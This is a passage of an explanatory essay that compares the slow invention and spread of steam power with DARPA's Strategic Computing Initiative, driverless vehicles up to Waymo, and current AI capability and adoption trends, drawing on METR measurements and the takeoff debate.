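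MOSIS, a chip-making service, was just as useful. A researcher could e-mail a design and get chips back within about two months for a few hundred dollars, because the service made many people's chips in one batch. Kahn had funded MOSIS before SCI began, and it continued under the program. In 1989, its busiest year, it handled 1,880 projects.

Even the AI work produced something valuable. DART, a planning program, helped the US military organise transport and supplies for the Gulf War of 1991. Roland and Shiman report the view that DART justified everything SCI spent on AI. Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, said that within months it had paid back thirty years of the agency's AI spending. The large return he claimed may partly reflect how expensive wars are and how badly the military had planned its transport before.

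### Managers or missing parts?

In their conclusion, Roland and Shiman write that the program "failed for want of connection", meaning that its components, researchers and users never came together in one system. They have plenty of evidence, including at least eight attempts to give SCI a management scheme and the departure of most of its founders by the end of 1985. Martin Marietta's engineers were so busy preparing public demonstrations that they avoided the new software university researchers were writing for them. At IntelliCorp, after the research leader left, each person worked on a separate piece without anyone making the pieces fit together.

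In *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, the essayist Gwern Branwen (2018) thinks managers had little to do with SCI's failure. He thinks its expert systems and robots failed because they were hard to build or needed computing power that did not exist, and that no reorganisation could have changed that. He writes that Hero could invent the steam engine, but "you don't get steam engine trains until it's steam ...". In the 1980s, AI had too little computing power and no methods that could have made good use of more.

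The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Roland and Shiman themselves say that the general expert system was impossible with the knowledge of the time. They accept that a master plan can work for something like the Apollo spacecraft, whose parts existed or were within reach, but not for a project that needs parts nobody has invented yet. The remaining dispute is over how much better SCI could have done under better management.

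Two cases support Gwern, though the first is a rough test. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon, a university known for cooperation between laboratories, ran their own SCI vehicle, Navlab, free of Martin Marietta's demonstration schedule. They too found that no single vision system could handle every road, and they still thought so in 1991. Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had entirely different managers, also disappointed.

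However, the next Navlab is evidence on the other side. The Carnegie Mellon team built it in the early 1990s using neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, and it drove at up to 62 miles an hour on the highway. SCI's planners had discounted neural networks, so they seem to have missed a method that could have been useful on the computers of the time, or of a few years later. Highway driving is easier than most other driving, but it was one of the planners' goals.

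Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, has since made Gwern's case much stronger by showing that SCI's goals were achievable, though not with SCI's methods. These networks learn directly from raw images and sound, so nobody has to write the rules, and they keep improving as they get more data and computing power. One family of networks turned out to be good at tasks as different as picking out objects in a picture and translating between languages, although Saul Amarel, who took over Kahn's office in 1985, had believed that there was no universal mechanism for solving problems.

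Gwern also repeats neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's explanation of why the networks did not work well in the 1980s. Computers were thousands of times too slow, datasets were thousands of times too small, and researchers had some details of the networks wrong. No government program could have made 1985's computers thousands of times faster, but researchers with more money might have corrected those details sooner.

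### Could anyone have known in advance?

Anyone can say after a failure that the time was not ripe. Kahn and his colleagues thought in 1983 that it was, and so did others. Salisbury notes that in 1981 a panel of civilian experts ranked AI second among the technologies most likely to transform defence in the 1990s. If "ripe" only means that the invention eventually worked, no failure or success could count against the idea of steam engine time.

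The idea of "steam engine time" can be proved wrong only if someone lists the necessary conditions beforehand. An invention that succeeded without one of them would then be evidence against the list, and an invention that arrived centuries after all of them were in place would be evidence against the claim that someone soon takes the opportunity. Savery's steam pump may be an example of such a delay. If Howes is right that it didn't depend on the science of the vacuum, perhaps people could have built one long before 1698 if someone had tried.

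SCI's planners named computing power as a condition for success, but the expert systems still failed after computers became much faster, so other conditions were missing from the plan. Some people doubted the plan from the start. Severo Ornstein, who had worked with Kahn on the forerunner of the internet, wrote with colleagues in 1984 that it showed "ordinary naivete" and "unwarranted optimism". They were right, although a general suspicion of big promises would also have counted against some projects that worked.

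Gwern's more specific lesson is to ask whether a method will scale. People could have asked this about expert systems in 1983, when it was already clear that most of the effort of building them went into writing rules. A method that passes this test may still fail for some other reason, but people can at least apply the test before they spend the money.

### From the Denver test track to Waymo

People who talk of waiting for the right time also overlook those who bring it closer. DARPA returned to driverless vehicles in 2004 and 2005 with the Grand Challenge, two desert races with a cash prize. William Whittaker, whose laboratory at Carnegie Mellon had built Navlab, led the university's team. Google hired people from the leading teams for the project that became Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Gwern calls SCI's vehicles direct ancestors of the Grand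 Challenge and doubts that Waymo would exist without it. He is less sure that SCI's mixed results encouraged DARPA to hold the races.

Waymo is now a large business. Its service reached 14 cities at the start of September 2026, when it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It opened in Las Vegas within two weeks, but London had still not issued a permit for the service Waymo had planned to open there that month (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas*). Waymo reports over 20 million trips in total in *Servus München* (2026). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September, but nearly half the miles its cars now drive are without a passenger, as Hubbard (2026) points out in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

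This history suggests that public money can help create the missing conditions, in this case by training people and giving them problems to work on. It also shows the limits of that help. More than thirty years passed between the Denver vehicle's first demonstration and the first driverless taxi service open to the public. Much of what changed in between was the price of computing, which fell mainly because of demand from ordinary customers. Gwern thinks DARPA is so small compared with the world economy that it can do little more than notice which technologies are maturing and fill the gaps.

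### How well does Hero fit?

Like SCI's expert systems, Hero's ball worked on a small scale but was the wrong design to build on. More heat would not have made the ball a useful engine, just as more computing power did not make expert systems succeed. Newcomen's engine and deep learning did not develop from these earlier designs.

The comparison works less well for the rest of the program. Unlike Hero's ball, SCI was a billion-dollar attempt to reach a stated goal by a deadline. The driverless vehicles also had successors within a few years, built by some of the same people, and these could use chips that improved every year for reasons unrelated to driving. No ancient engineer is known to have developed Hero's ball further, and no Roman industry was making better boilers for other purposes.

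## What does the case show about how fast AI will improve and spread?

The history of steam contains two long delays, and many people who apply it to AI treat them as one. The first was an invention lag, the time between the first demonstration of a principle and the first useful version. About 1,650 years passed between Hero's aeolipile and Newcomen's engine of 1712. The second was slow diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology that already works. More than a century passed after Newcomen's engine before steam overtook water as a source of industrial power in Britain. An invention lag in AI would mean that today's methods lack something essential, and nobody could say when it would be found. Slow diffusion would mean that good AI exists but businesses take decades to make full use of it.

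The length of the invention lag depends on which principle one counts. Practical steam turbines came some 1,800 years after Hero's ball, but Newcomen's engine came only about twenty years after Papin's piston of about 1690. Few named writers use Hero's ball itself to discuss AI. Gwern does so in his essay on SCI, but most of the others start with Savery, Newcomen or Watt, whose machines people bought.

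The dates for diffusion are more certain. Those below come from Jason Crawford's essay *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024), on Roots of Progress, and from The Economist's *The AI boom* (2023).

| What happened | When | Years after Newcomen's engine |
|---|---|---|
| Factories began to use engines widely | after the 1760s | more than 50 |
| Steamships and locomotives appeared | early 1800s | about 100 |
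| Steam overtook water power in Britain | 1830s | about 120 |
| Steam's contribution to British productivity growth peaked | after 1850 | about 140 or more |
| Steam overtook water power in the United States | 1860s | about 150 |
| Tractors, with petrol engines, began to replace farm horses | early 1900s | about 200 |

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts made the productivity estimate. He attributes the delay to the fact that the industries using steam early on were only a small part of the economy, as Kishtainy (2025) reports in *A New Industrial Revolution?*.

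### Do inventions improve in jumps?

People who study the risks of AI disagree about its takeoff, the period in which it goes from modest to transformative abilities. One way to forecast it is to look at how earlier inventions developed. Korzekwa (2022) did this for the research group AI Impacts in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*. He noticed that the first version of an invention is almost always close to useless, and that improvement then speeds up. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. But sailing ships had taken about 300 years to double their average speed on the crossing, and steamships took only about 50. The first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication, but for more than 15 years afterwards the maximum laser intensity doubled about every six months.

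Korzekwa suggests that inventors who are struggling to make something work at all ignore most practical concerns, which leaves many easy improvements for later. He also found that major inventions tend to follow a run of smaller ones, and that experts often disagree about which method will work until one does. He puts the chance that at least one of these patterns is mostly wrong at roughly 50 percent. His clearest exception is the atomic bomb, which was devastating from the start. Its makers had very little uranium and plutonium and needed a usable weapon quickly, so they solved many of the practical problems before they tested anything. Private companies now spend billions on AI, and he thinks a state that did so might likewise produce a first version that was already dangerous.

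Hero's ball fits the first of these patterns, because it was useless, but not the second, because nobody improved it for centuries. Savery's pump of 1698 is a better starting point, because Newcomen had a much better machine running within 14 years, though the next big gain in efficiency took about sixty more.

The same machines come up in the 2021 debate over AI takeoff between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI safety researchers. Christiano expects a gradual takeoff, in which slightly weaker systems do valuable work before any system transforms the world. Yudkowsky thinks AI could go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability very quickly. People who side with Christiano point out that steam power had no single breakthrough. Savery, Newcomen and Watt each improved on the machine before, and engines went from pumping water to driving factories and pulling trains.

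Yudkowsky could accept all of this. The first very capable AI may be weak compared with later ones and still be powerful enough to change the world, as the first atomic bombs were. How much a first version can do depends on the technology, and we can't learn that about AI from steam engines.

People who use such histories can also find a smooth trend behind almost any invention if they are free to choose the measure. Newcomen's engine was a far greater advance on Hero's ball in power than in efficiency. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic cut the time a signal took from days to seconds, but a message the length of a couple of tweets took a day to send. The history of steam therefore supports Christiano's case only if his supporters can say in advance which measure of AI matters, and why.

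### Could a much better method still be undiscovered?

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues for a sudden takeoff on grounds closer to Hero's case. Byrnes believes that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, are the wrong method and will never become superintelligent. He cites the human brain as evidence that a better method exists. A single brain design, simple enough to fit in our genes, let people invent farming, science and computers, and nobody yet knows how it learns. Once researchers find a comparable method, he expects training a human-level system to take about the computing power of one gaming graphics card. Getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence might then take 0 to 30 person-years of research.

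Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive many years later than they could have, so with this much money at stake, one might expect somebody to have found such a method already. But he names a few inventions that did arrive late: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 (thickest where the player usually hits the ball), and arguably the nuclear chain reaction. Savery's pump may be another.

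Most of these are poor comparisons, because few people were looking for a better suitcase and thousands are looking for better AI. Byrnes also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that makes a better comparison because it was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize and attempts by many able people. But a proof came in November 2026 with the help of AI, which suggests that today's AI might also shorten the search for the method Byrnes has in mind. He expects LLMs to help in that search but doubts they will make the discovery themselves.

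The history of steam power makes it easier to believe that a valuable method can go unnoticed for a long time. It doesn't make the rest of his forecast more likely, because engineers worked on Newcomen's engine for another century before it could pull a train.

### Why did steam spread so slowly?

Crawford blames the slow spread of steam power mostly on the engines. Newcomen's engine could only push and pull, so the best way to run a factory with one was to pump water uphill and let it flow down over a water wheel. Even Watt's engine was too heavy for a locomotive, and steam engines never became light enough for most farm work. Each new use had to wait for a better engine, so much of what looks like slow diffusion was a series of further inventions.

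Electric motors spread slowly for a different reason. They existed in the late 1800s but took about fifty years to transform factories. Owners gained little by replacing the steam engine with a single large motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the flow of work. A better motor would not have shortened the delay much.

Crawford expects AI to meet both kinds of obstacle and guesses that the transition will take decades. He adds that early effects can be misleading. Railways at first increased the number of horses, because people needed them to carry goods between the station and the farm.

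The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasise reorganisation more in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. They argue that adoption can't outpace changes in how people and organisations work, and that it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if the methods improve quickly.

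Critics of this view answer that AI could improve and spread faster than engines and motors did. People had to build, transport and house every steam engine and supply it with coal, while a company can release a better AI model to all its customers on the same day. AI can also do some of the work of adapting itself to a business, and some of the research that leads to the next model. Steam engines aided their own spread a little by draining the mines that supplied their coal, but they could not design better engines. Byrnes goes further and expects future AI to need no adapting, because it will learn a new job as a person does.

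Kishtainy takes a middle position. Computers raised productivity faster than steam had, and AI may do so faster still. But much of the economy is physical, and a machine would have to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe crying toddlers to take it over.

### How fast is AI improving?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software, a rate of tenfold a year. METR (2026) had put the doubling time at about 7 months for 2019 to 2025, or a little over threefold a year. Public models can now handle tasks of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

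When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task, the trend's doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves are less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Crawford's description of AI in 2024 as having little memory and little ability to plan is already out of date.

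It is less clear how far the trend applies outside tests. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check, and these are also the easiest to train AI on. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

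*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. The estimated length of tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of this gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, an objection Naam discusses. The effect could be large, because a model can't reach 80 percent if more than a fifth of the requests are impossible.

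The best evidence that AI now speeds up its own development comes from the AI company Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

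If the finding is right, it counts against the view that extra AI researchers help little without more computers for their experiments. Davidson (2026) concludes this in *Updates from METR report*, but warns that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

### How fast is it spreading?

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that 25.0 percent of business establishments in the US Census Bureau's survey use AI. The figure was about 19 percent in March, according to Fortune (2026). That rise of six percentage points in nine months was faster than firms had expected. If it continued at the same pace, half of all establishments would be using AI in about three more years.

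This is far faster than steam, but the two figures measure different things. Steam overtook water when it supplied more power to industry, whereas the survey counts any business that uses AI in at least one function. A firm that drafts a few letters with a chatbot therefore counts the same as one that has rebuilt its work around AI. Use also varies by industry, and exceeds 60 percent among computing and publishing firms.

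A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) found a likely reason in data from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, which can carry out programming tasks on their own, colleagues took longer to review new code and asked for changes to more of it. The firms had sped up coding without changing how they reviewed it, rather like a factory owner who installs an electric motor but keeps the old layout.

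Better AI may remove this obstacle by writing code that needs less checking, or by doing the checking itself. If so, the firms are like a mill owner waiting for Watt's steam engine, and the delay could be short. If they need people to take responsibility for what they release, the delay will last longer.

### AI after Newcomen

Present AI is well past the stage of Hero's aeolipile, since it does useful work that businesses pay for. It most resembles steam power in the decades between Newcomen and Watt. Newcomen's engine was first profitable at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing, much as AI has gone furthest in programming, where a computer can often check the answer. Both had to improve before they were much use elsewhere.

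Newcomen's engine took about sixty years to double in efficiency, while AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can do, doubles in under four months. These measures are different, and a model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily worth twice as much. Still, the difference in pace is so large that delays caused by an inadequate machine should be much shorter for AI than they were for steam. Delays caused by the way people organise their work will probably shrink less. AI could therefore spread through work like programming within years and still take decades to change physical work or work where mistakes are dangerous.

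AI may still be in an invention lag for tasks that depend on judgment. Nobody yet knows whether improving current methods will be enough for these tasks, or whether they need a method as different from today's as Newcomen's piston was from Hero's ball.
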